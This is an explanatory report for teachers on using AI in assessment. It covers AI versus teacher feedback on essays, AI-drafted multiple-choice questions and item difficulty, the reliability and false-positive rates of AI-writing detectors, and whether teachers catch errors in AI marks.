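In Liu and Shi's experiment, the two groups read different comments and knew where they came from, so it can't show whether students responded to what the comments said or to who wrote them. A better test gives everyone comments from the same source and changes only what they are told about it. Morris and Maes did this with 148 adults learning to program simple graphics. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments, but the researchers told 50 of the learners that a human teaching assistant had written theirs. Those who believed it,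 or weren't sure, worked longer than learners who knew their comments came from AI and had waited just as long for them (d = 0.61).

That is some evidence, though not strong, that the source matters in itself. The p-value was 0.013, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing five outcomes. They also excluded the 23 learners who didn't believe the label, and those who did believe it may have been keener anyway, although the two subgroups looked alike beforehand. The sceptics wrote simpler code and spent less time on it than learners who knew their comments came from AI. A teacher who sends AI comments under her own name therefore risks worse results than if she had said where they came from.

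Other experiments show that people's opinions of feedback change depending on whether they think a person or an AI wrote it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes research by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated AI feedback lower, especially for genuineness, after learning that an AI had written it. In the workplace experiment *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, employees read identical performance feedback, and those who thought a person had written it reported more motivation than those who thought an AI had.

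People may think less of AI feedback and still benefit from it as much. Morris and Maes cite a study by Lipnevich and Smith in which college students improved their essays after detailed feedback, whether they thought it came from an instructor or a computer. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, a trial of online treatment, found a similar pattern. Beforehand, 74% of participants thought feedback from a human therapist would make the treatment more credible, but participants' symptoms afterwards were comparable regardless of the feedback's actual or believed source.

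The content and timing of feedback also affect motivation, sometimes in the AI's favour. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants found AI feedback more motivating than educators' feedback, but the AI responded in real time and the educators' feedback was fixed. Han and Wang found no difference in motivation among their three classes. AI comments seem to motivate students more than no comments. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-graders learning English, in which AI feedback raised motivation for future writing tasks (d = 0.36) compared with a general instruction to revise.

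Knowing that a person wrote the comments probably motivates students modestly, and nobody has shown that they write worse without this motivation. But the experiments were short, and a single session can't show whether students would lose interest after three years of receiving only AI comments.

Some students may also prefer AI feedback because they would be embarrassed to show a teacher a weak first draft. FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* reports a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities, about half of whom had used AI for feedback. They trusted teachers more, with 90.5% calling teachers' feedback trustworthy and 60.1% saying the same of AI's, but 91.3% said that AI feedback didn't make them feel bad.

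### Sent directly, edited or written by the teacher

The history teacher can send AI comments to her 30 students unread, edit them first, or write her own. None of the trials discussed here compares all three. Lu and colleagues did not test unedited AI comments, and Liu and Shi did not test AI comments edited by a teacher.

| | AI comments sent directly | AI comments a teacher edits | Teacher's comments only |
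|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's time for 30 essays | Almost none | No saving in Lu and colleagues' trial | 7.5 hours at 15 minutes each |
| Next draft | Within about 4 marks in 100 of a teacher's (Liu and Shi) | Better than people's comments alone (Lu and colleagues) | Better than no comments (Liu and Shi) |
| Later work | Worse than with a teacher's comments (Han and Wang) | No better on a quiz (Lu and colleagues) | Best on a new essay (Han and Wang) |
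| Motivation | Slightly lower than with a teacher (Liu and Shi) | Unknown | Highest (Liu and Shi) |
| Who can catch a wrong comment | The student | The teacher, then the student | The student |

Sending AI comments directly to students makes most sense for drafts that would otherwise get no comments, since students who received them this way scored about six marks lower in Liu and Shi's experiment. The teacher should still read a few of the comments first, because the same factual error about the League could appear in several of them. She might also write her own comments for the students who know least about the topic, since they are the least likely to notice a mistake.

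Editing the AI's comments suits a teacher who already comments on every draft and wants to give students fuller ones. It won't save her much time, and if she hurries, she ends up sending the AI's comments more or less unread under her own name. The evidence on editing also comes from assistants who checked carefully and knew that researchers were logging their work.

A teacher's comments are most valuable where her knowledge of the class matters. Students in Han and Wang's study said that their teacher pitched comments at their level and linked problems to the textbook. But they also complained that she took at least a week and sometimes missed things. A teacher could still give every draft her attention without writing full comments, by reading it, letting the software list the problems, and adding a sentence of her own about the argument. Liu and Shi suggest a related experiment that would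 vary whether a teacher endorses the AI's comments.

For the final essay, which counts towards the grade, the teacher could set the mark before asking the software for comments, so that the AI's opinion can't influence it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long experiment with this order. Assistants finished grading a piece of homework before they saw an AI draft of the feedback, and they could then use the draft, change it or send nothing.

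## Can AI write good test questions?

An LLM can draft multiple-choice questions that work about as well with real students as questions by human experts, provided that experts first throw out the bad ones and correct the rest. Without that review, AI questions are usually worse. Models also can't yet reliably predict how hard a new question will be. Human checking is more practical here than in marking, because a person has to read every student's essay to check an AI's marks properly, but needs to check each question only once, before anyone sits the test.

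### From a topic to a finished question

Suppose the history teacher wants a short multiple-choice quiz on the League of Nations. Exam bodies develop a question (they call it an item) in six steps:

1. They state what the question should measure, such as whether students know when and why countries left the League.
2. A writer drafts the question, the correct answer (the key) and the wrong options (distractors), which should tempt a student who doesn't know the answer.
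3. Experts check the facts, the key, the wording and the level.
4. Students try the question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to place new questions in a live exam without counting them towards the score.
5. Statisticians use the answers to estimate the question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones.
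6. The exam body keeps the question, revises it or drops it.

The teacher's quiz goes through only the first three steps. Suppose an LLM drafts "Which country announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations?", with Germany as the key and Britain, Italy and Japan as distractors. Japan also announced its withdrawal that year, so the question has two correct answers. A reviewer who knows the period can replace Japan with France. If nobody notices the error, a student who chooses Japan loses a mark for a correct answer, and students who know the period well may do worse on the question than those who know only about Germany's withdrawal.

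Software wrote questions long before LLMs, mostly from templates. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, "a + b = ?", where a computer fills in the numbers and calculates the correct answer. An expert who has checked the template has in effect checked every question made from it. However, people have to write each template, and few history questions fit one.

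An LLM can draft a question on almost any topic, but someone has to check each one. It mostly saves drafting time, and the saving can be considerable because an inexperienced writer may spend over 90 minutes on one good question. It doesn't shorten the work of choosing topics, trialling questions or deciding which to keep, and it can add to the reviewing. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), a paper on questionnaires, warns that models can now produce items faster than specialists can evaluate them. One compromise is to have the LLM draft templates for experts to check.

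### How difficulty affects a score

The simplest model of difficulty puts students and questions on the same scale, where 0 is usually the average student's ability:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. A student of ability 0 has a 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50% chance on a question of difficulty 0. On a question of difficulty 1, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.718), or about 27%.

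Suppose an exam body believes that its 20 questions have difficulty 0, but they actually have difficulty 1. The average student, whose ability is 0, gets about 5 right instead of 10. The exam body will conclude that this student's ability is −1, because a student with that ability has a 27% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. If everyone sits the same test, the ranking of students stays the same, but some students fail who should have passed. If students sit different versions, the ranking can be wrong too.

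A slightly fuller model multiplies (ability − difficulty) by the question's discrimination. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a student of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a student of ability −1 has a 27% chance. With a discrimination of 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, so the question does little to distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. When discrimination is negative, weaker students do better than stronger ones, which often means the answer key is wrong.

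### AI questions in front of real students

Until recently, researchers mostly asked experts whether AI-written questions looked good. In *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies from health education. Eight had given the questions to students, and only five had compared them with human-written ones. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

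Several newer studies do both. Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025) at the University of St Andrews had GPT-4 write 220 questions for a medical course (*Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*). Staff accepted 49 unchanged, made minor changes to 103 and rejected 68, or 31%. One rejected question described a patient with low haemoglobin and asked for the diagnosis, which was anaemia. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) in Cologne also had experts remove or correct faulty questions first (*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*).

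Other researchers did less checking. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) used questions from Microsoft's free Copilot. A paediatrician confirmed that the content was suitable and the answers correct, but nobody changed anything except spelling and grammar. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* (Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, 2025) mixed barely edited AI questions with questions from TIMSS, an international test of maths and science. Isley and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write and judge the questions, then compared them with questions from a practice paper for the American AP Statistics exam.

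| Study | Test-takers | Questions (AI, human) | Difficulty (AI, human) | Discrimination (AI, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 142 medical students, Scotland | 50, 50 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Linde and colleagues | 128 medical students and doctors, Germany | 24, 24 | 67%, 65% correct | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Knight and colleagues | 159 medical students, Australia | 25, 25 | 66%, under 60% correct | 0.19, 0.29 |
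| Muszyński and colleagues | 1,201 fourth-graders, Poland | 96, 95 | 32, 5 questions far too easy or too hard | 15, 6 questions low or negative |
| Isley and colleagues | 1,686 college students, US | 10 per class | 60%, 39% correct | 1.3, 1.2 |

The studies calculated discrimination in different ways, so those figures are comparable only within a row.

AI questions did about as well as human-written ones where experts had screened them, and worse in the Australian and Polish studies, where experts had not. The subjects and models also differed, so screening may not be the whole explanation. The Polish study offers a more direct test, because experts had selected a third of its AI questions. Selection helped in science, where 3 of the 16 selected questions were far too easy or too hard, compared with 15 of the other 32. It did not help in maths, where the figures were 6 of 16 and 8 of 32,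 though the numbers in both subjects are small.

Isley and colleagues got the best result for unreviewed AI questions, which separated stronger from weaker students slightly better than the AP questions did. But they didn't assign classes to the two kinds of exam at random, and the AP questions came from an old practice paper, not from an expert who knew each course. Microsoft part-funded the study. The Cologne study found no difference, but with only 24 questions of each kind, it could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points.

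The human questions had flaws too. In the Polish study, 18 of the 47 TIMSS maths questions had at least one statistical problem, usually a distractor that hardly anyone chose, compared with 23 of the 48 AI questions. AI questions also often have distractors that few students choose. In the Australian exam, 47% of the AI's distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35% of the paediatrician's.

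In the Australian and American studies, students got more of the AI questions right than the human ones, but AI questions aren't always easier. The AI's science questions for Polish children were often too hard. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students scored 83% on their instructor's own questions and 74% on the AI's, even though the instructor had used only AI questions that passed two rounds of checks. In contrast, the 17 GPT-4o exam questions in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) were very easy. At their average difficulty (−4.31) and discrimination (0.75), an average student would have about a 96% chance of answering correctly. The paper concludes that GPT-4o can match human question writers, but it had no human-written questions for comparison.

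### Predicting difficulty without a trial

Trials of new test questions are slow and expensive, and they risk leaking the questions before an exam body uses them. If software could predict a question's difficulty from its text, exam bodies could skip the trials, and teachers would have difficulty estimates they have never had for their own questions.

AI predictions of question difficulty are still poor. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) describes a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions. The best entry's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the real values, and its typical error was 0.299, compared with 0.311 for guessing the average every time. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), researchers asked LLMs directly what percentage of American students would solve each of a set of national maths test questions. The correlations with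 the real percentages ran from −0.139 to 0.137, so the estimates were close to useless.

Having LLMs answer as students at different levels and counting their mistakes works better. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports encouraging correlations from a version of this method, but concludes that formal exams still need trials with real students. Discrimination may be even harder to predict. In the Polish study, asking for "more challenging" questions didn't consistently produce harder ones.

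### The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as proof of English, combines AI drafting with human review on a large scale. It is adaptive, meaning the computer chooses each question based on how the test-taker has done so far. The test therefore needs a very large stock of questions and a measure of how hard each one is.

Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) describes the development process as "human-in-the-loop" generative AI. Slides from Duolingo (2024) list the human and statistical checks, including reviews of quality, content, and fairness and bias, pilots, pretesting and a yearly evaluation. One statistical check looks for questions on which people with the same level of English but different backgrounds, such as men and women, have different chances of success.

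*AutoIRT* (2024) explains how Duolingo can estimate the difficulty of new vocabulary questions from their text alone, then adjust those estimates using test-takers' answers. One such question asks whether "newbacal" is a real word. Difficulty is probably easier to predict for single words than for medical cases, so the method may not transfer to other exams.

Duolingo researchers reported, according to VentureBeat, that their method ranked test-takers in 2018 almost exactly as traditional piloting would have, and that scores had a correlation of 0.73 with tests such as TOEFL. Those figures are old and come from the test's maker. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) provides an outside view, though its publisher, ETS, makes the rival TOEFL. Cushing finds that both tests give evidence of general English, but that TOEFL has longer passages and more tasks that combine several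 texts. She argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated question writing and scoring limits how much academic English its test can cover.

ETS has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check it by comparing the tests. It also points to a limit on human review, because Duolingo's reviewers can reject a biased or inaccurate question but can't make up for a kind of question the software never drafts.

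### What a teacher still has to decide

Teachers have to decide what to test before they write a prompt. An LLM asked for ten questions on the League will readily supply dates and names, and the teacher has to decide whether those matter more than the reasons the League failed. Daniella McNamara of Arizona State University, quoted by Peetz Stephens, says teachers should clearly understand a test's goal before they give it. Even with a stated goal, an LLM may write a question that doesn't match it. At St Andrews, GPT-4 received a learning outcome about medicines legislation and wrote a question on which diabetes drug to prescribe first "according to UK medicine legislation", although no UK legislation specifies this.

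The teacher should then answer every question herself without looking at the AI's key, and investigate any differences. She also needs to check the wording, because a long or negatively phrased question can cause a student who knows the history but is still learning English to answer incorrectly. A colleague's opinion is useful too, although reviewers often disagree about quality. In the Cologne study, four experts rated the same questions, and their agreement was close to zero (an intraclass correlation of 0.07 for teaching quality and 0.18 for suitability).

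Setting a pass mark takes both a judgement and an estimate. Someone has to judge how much a student who only just deserves to pass should know, which no trial can settle. Someone also has to estimate how such a student would do on these particular questions. In the Angoff method, which many professional exams use, judges estimate the chance that a borderline student would get each question right, then add up the chances. For a borderline student of ability 0, ten questions of difficulty 0 give a pass mark of 5, and ten questions of difficulty 1 give 2.7, or about 3.

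Many medical schools use a fixed pass mark, which doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tests. In Isley and colleagues' study, a student of ability 0 would have about a 64% chance of answering a typical AI question correctly and a 40% chance on a typical AP question. With a pass mark of 50%, that student would probably pass the AI test and fail the AP test with the same knowledge. A teacher who replaces her old quiz with an AI-written one therefore can't assume that last year's pass mark still works.

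### Why review matters more in a classroom

If an exam body's reviewers miss a second correct answer, the trial will probably reveal it, because strong students will keep choosing an option that is marked wrong. The exam body can then drop the question before it affects anyone's mark. The history teacher has no trial, so her review is the only check before the quiz counts.

Her results can't fully replace a trial, because 30 students are too few. If half of all similar students would get a question right, the share in her class would typically differ from 50% by about 9 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09). Her results can still reveal a serious mistake. If most of her best students choose Japan, she should look at the question again, give them the mark and recalculate the totals. She can also save the questions that worked and reuse them next year, gradually collecting some of the evidence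 an exam body gets from a trial.

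## Can a teacher act on a plagiarism or AI-writing detector?

A teacher can act on a plagiarism report once she has read the copied passage beside its source. An AI-writing detector gives her only a score, with no source to compare. The best detectors now rarely flag work that a person wrote without AI, so a flag is a good reason to ask a student questions. It isn't enough for a penalty, because the teacher usually doesn't know how many of her students use AI or what a flagged student did with it.

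### A copied passage and a score

Most plagiarism detectors compare an essay with a large collection of web pages, publications and earlier student work, typically by looking for short runs of identical words. The detector's report gives the share of the essay that matches and shows each matching passage next to its source. If a paragraph on Manchuria also appears in an online encyclopaedia, the history teacher can read both versions and show them to the student.

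A plagiarism checker's similarity percentage means little by itself. An essay might match 25% because it properly quotes the Covenant of the League of Nations and lists the same books as other students' essays, while a 5% match might be a copied paragraph containing the whole argument. The software also misses translated passages, thorough rewording and essays written by someone else. When it does find a match, the teacher and the student can discuss the same piece of evidence.

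AI-writing detectors offer nothing like this, as Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. They combine the probabilities that a language model gives the words into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the words' probabilities)

Perplexity would be 2 if every word had a probability of 1/2, and 20 if every word had a probability of 1/20. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-written. These detectors may also measure "burstiness", or how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence. Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks that developers train on texts labelled as human or AI. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai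 are classifiers.

Suppose a detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated". *Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists several ways a teacher might interpret this: as the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing. Even a reliable detector can't give her the probability that this student cheated, because that also depends on how common cheating is.

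### How often a flag is wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent essays that it flags, but a teacher needs to know the share of flagged essays that are innocent. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays and its detector flags 80% of those that AI wrote.

| Essays AI wrote | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Innocent essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
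| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 5 | 1% |

If B is the share of essays that AI wrote, D the share of those that the detector finds, and F the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are wrong = F(1 − B) ÷ (F(1 − B) + D × B)

If a detector has a 1% false positive rate, a flag is almost certainly right when half the students used AI, but probably wrong when only one in a hundred did. A flag on an essay written under supervision, where students have less chance to use AI, is therefore much weaker evidence than the same flag on homework.

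Few schools know how common AI use is. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. In 2025, GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI. The programme was competitive and for adults, so this figure is weak evidence about a class of 15-year-olds. In March 2026 Ofqual told exam bodies that they had reported relatively few cases of AI misuse but that teachers were worried about its real extent. A low count could mean that few students cheat or that schools catch few of those who do.

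False positives also add up over a student's time at school. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays at random, a student who writes 40 of them has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). In practice, the detector may repeatedly flag honest students who write in a particular style, so a second flag on the same student is weaker evidence than it would be if errors were random.

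A school can reduce the risk of wrongly flagging an essay by raising the score needed to flag it, though it will then miss more AI writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest first setting a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate the school will accept, then choosing the detector that misses the least AI writing within that cap. They advise a strict cap in education.

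### Error rates in recent tests

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on AI versions of them. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by published writers and on passages that newer models wrote, either from a simple prompt or in imitation of one of those writers.

Two other tests used abstracts of research papers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) compared abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with new ones that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the articles. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 5,000 human-written abstracts and others that AI had rewritten.

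| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0.0% | 1–3%, depending on the model |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% (simple prompt), 10% (imitation) |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0%, 18% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1%, 11% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 16% |
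| *Large Language Model Turnover* | Pangram | 0.02% | 26.5–45.2%, depending on the field |

The Jabarian and Imas figures use a score threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a free open-source detector in the same test wrongly flagged 95% of the human-written passages, so the results for the paid products don't apply to every detector a teacher might find online.

A detector that made no false flags in 495 passages could still have a true false-flag rate of about 0.6%, which would mean five false flags among 900 innocent students. The applications that Isley and colleagues collected from before ChatGPT, each with five essays, are closer to student work. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of those applicants and Pangram 0.3%.

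Independent tests broadly support the makers' claims about false positives. Karr and colleagues note that the makers advertise rates below 1%. Pangram reports 0.0041% for its newest model, or one document in about 24,000, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. The test on 5,000 abstracts found one false flag, which fits any true rate between 0.0005% and 0.11%, too wide a range to confirm or refute Pangram's figure. None of these tests included Turnitin, which many universities use. Turnitin says its detector shouldn't be the sole basis for action against a student, and it no longer shows exact scores below 20% because of false positives in that range.

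A school can't safely assume that a detector errs as rarely on the school's own students as on published prose, or that the school and the researchers agree on what counts as AI writing. A reasonable argument for punishing students solely because the best detectors flag them depends on both assumptions. The argument is that with a false positive rate of 0.02% and 100 AI-written essays in 1,000, only about one flag in 450 would be wrong, and schools often act on much weaker evidence.

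### Students writing in a second language

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. According to *Who Wrote This?*, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made them more likely to be flagged, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Writers with a small vocabulary tend to use predictable words, and these detectors treated predictable words as a sign of AI.

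The sample was small and the detectors are now out of date. More recent results vary with the tool and the language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic texts that non-native English writers produced before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After human editors improved the English, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English.

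Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants or TOEFL takers more often, but those applicants wrote English well enough to apply to a competitive master's programme. The history teacher would need a test of a current detector on school essays by students learning English, and none of these studies provides one.

Other groups may also face more false flags. Chambers and Kelley ran Reddit posts through an old detector designed for GPT-2. After they cut all the posts to 300 words, it flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% of posts from other forums. The absolute difference is small, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic.

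A teacher might run a flagged essay through a second detector, which can help a great deal with ordinary prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. In Liang's study, however, the detectors made the same mistakes. All seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, when independent errors would have produced at most three such essays. If a student has a limited vocabulary, similar detectors may agree only because of that vocabulary.

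### Essays that AI only polished

The student with the flagged League essay may have written it herself and then asked a chatbot to improve the wording. Karr and colleagues tested a similar case by having Gemini rewrite the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. Gemini was told to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so it did more than correct grammar.

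A school's rules determine whether those flags are mistakes. If the school bans all AI help, Pangram correctly flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and missed the rest. If it allows help with wording, a school that acted on those flags would have accused the writers of that 64% even though they followed the rules. Published error rates also depend on whether researchers count rewritten text as AI text. The test in which Pangram missed 26.5% to 45.2% of rewritten abstracts counted them all as AI text.

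GPTZero and Pangram also have a "mixed" label, but when Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags, the rate of false flags on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold. The labels also vary between products. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them human and GPTZero only 10.5%, so GPTZero was stricter on these reviews, although Pangram had been stricter on the abstracts.

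A school needs to say what help it allows before it starts using a detector. If a history teacher tells her class "no AI" and doesn't mention grammar checkers or translation, a flagged student may have followed the rule as they understood it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends that institutions agree on these rules instead of leaving them to individual instructors.

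### What a fair decision needs

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026), an advice note to exam bodies, says they should use detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". It also advises them to consider false positives, false negatives and how people interpret the results. The note creates no new rules and doesn't specify how much other evidence is enough.

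A professor at Adelphi University in New York gave Orion Newby a zero after Turnitin scored his essay as 100% AI. Newby said he had written it with help from tutors in a university programme for students with learning and neurological disorders, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Two other detectors classed the essay as entirely human. Newby told The Times that the university refused his repeated requests to see the evidence, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*. His family spent more than $100,000 on the court case. In January 2026 a judge reversed the penalty and ordered the university to clear his record. The court found fault with the basis of the decision and the appeal process, according to Tan and Cheong in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*.

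The judgment concerns how one university treated one student, and it doesn't stop other universities from using detectors. However, Dagens PS reports that Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins don't let teachers use them as evidence in accusations. Students can also succeed without going to court. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for suspected AI use. Such cases don't show how often accusations are wrong, because students who accept a penalty rarely make the news.

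If a detector flags one of the League essays, the teacher can look for evidence about that particular student. Each kind has weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, notes and version history | The student developed the essay over several days | A student can retype AI text by hand, and honest students don't always keep drafts |
| A conversation about the essay | The student can explain the argument and say where the facts came from | Some honest students are too nervous to explain it well, and some cheats learn the essay beforehand |
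| Earlier supervised writing | The student's usual style and knowledge | Timed work is often weaker, and a tutor may have helped with the essay |
| The references | The essay cites books that don't exist | Students sometimes copy references from unreliable websites |

Asking flagged students to explain their essays can help a lot in judging whether they used AI. In the school where AI wrote 10 of the 1,000 essays, the detector flagged 8 of those and 10 that students wrote themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of innocent students can explain their essays well, but only 30% of those who used AI can. About six of the flagged AI users and one innocent student would then explain theirs badly. Among flagged students who explain their essays badly, about 85% used AI, compared with 45% of all flagged students. One of those seven students is still innocent, so the school would want more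 evidence before imposing a serious penalty.

The school also has to set a standard of proof, meaning how sure it must be before it punishes someone. Many institutions use "more likely than not". In the school where AI wrote 100 essays and the false positive rate is 1%, 90% of flags are right, so a flag alone would meet that standard. But punishing every flagged student there would include nine innocent ones. The school should therefore also require evidence specific to the student, and a higher standard for penalties such as expulsion.

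Preferably, someone other than the teacher who made the accusation should decide the case. The student needs to see all the evidence, including the detector's score, in time to reply to it. An appeal should go to someone new who reviews the evidence again as well as checking that the school followed its procedure.

The history teacher may not need to prove misconduct, because she has to report how well the student can explain the League's failure. She could have the whole class write a short supervised answer on the same topic and count it towards the mark, which avoids singling anyone out. Ofqual lists supervision as one way to reduce the risk, but warns that changes like this can alter what an assessment measures. Without internet access, for example, students can't show that they know how to research a question.

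### When the reviewer has already seen the flag

Asking a person to confirm a flag helps only if that person can reach a different conclusion. A reviewer who has just read "98% AI" may see a tidy paragraph as further proof, when she would otherwise have praised it. Direct experiments on this effect are hard to find, although researchers have studied whether teachers defer to AI-generated marks.

The closest evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. The officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for a separate measure of quality and for whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI-written. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, but an unmeasured flaw in the essays could also have caused both. The possibility is still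 a reason for a teacher to decide the mark before looking at a detector's report.

Reviewers' own suspicions are still unreliable when the report is hidden. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the admissions officers would have ranked the AI essay as more suspicious only about 70% of the time, well below the accuracy of commercial detectors. Prejudice may also affect who gets accused. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These are the students' own accounts, and they don't show whether the accusations came from teachers' suspicions or detectors' errors.

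A school can keep the two judgements apart by having a colleague read the flagged essay and the student's drafts without seeing the score. To hide which student is under suspicion, the teacher could include two or three unflagged essays from the same class. The colleague writes down what she thinks of each essay before seeing the report. That would be too much work for every essay, but a school could manage it for the few cases each term that might end in a penalty.

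## Do teachers catch the mistakes in AI marks?

Teachers who review AI marks catch some mistakes and miss others. In an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, those shown a wrong mark gave, on average, a final mark about halfway between it and the right one. They corrected less of the error when the mark was too harsh and they believed an AI had given it. Reviewers also change some marks that were right, so the value of a review depends partly on how often the software is wrong.

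### What a reviewer has to do

A teacher who reviews an AI mark has to notice a mistake before she can correct it, which with an essay usually means reading the essay and forming her own view. She also needs enough time to do that, the confidence to overrule software that her school chose, and a reason to bother, since approving a mark takes one click and changing it means defending a different one. Most guidance assumes that she will correct the mark if it is wrong. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou sums up the usual reassurance as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

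If each of these four things happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the teacher would correct only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the wrong marks. The 80% is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a review can fail often even when each part of it usually works.

Two different things can go wrong when she sees the software's mark first. Suppose the history teacher would have given an essay 64, but the software suggests 52 and she settles on 58. Her mark has moved towards the suggestion, which is anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures the size of the pull like this:

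pull = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − own|)

Here the pull is 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had kept her 64 and 1 if she had adopted the 52.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite having evidence that should lead one to correct it. In the pathology study, a case counts as automation bias when a person's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a cutoff, but the AI's estimate and the person's final one were both on the wrong side. The student whose other work averages 58 needs 63 on the essay to reach the advanced class. If 64 was the right mark, the teacher's 58 is a case of automation bias as well as anchoring, and it keeps the student out of that class.

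Under-reliance is the reverse error, in which a reviewer rejects correct advice and gets the answer wrong. A teacher might lower a correct AI mark of 64 to 58 because she assumes that AI marks are too high.

### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

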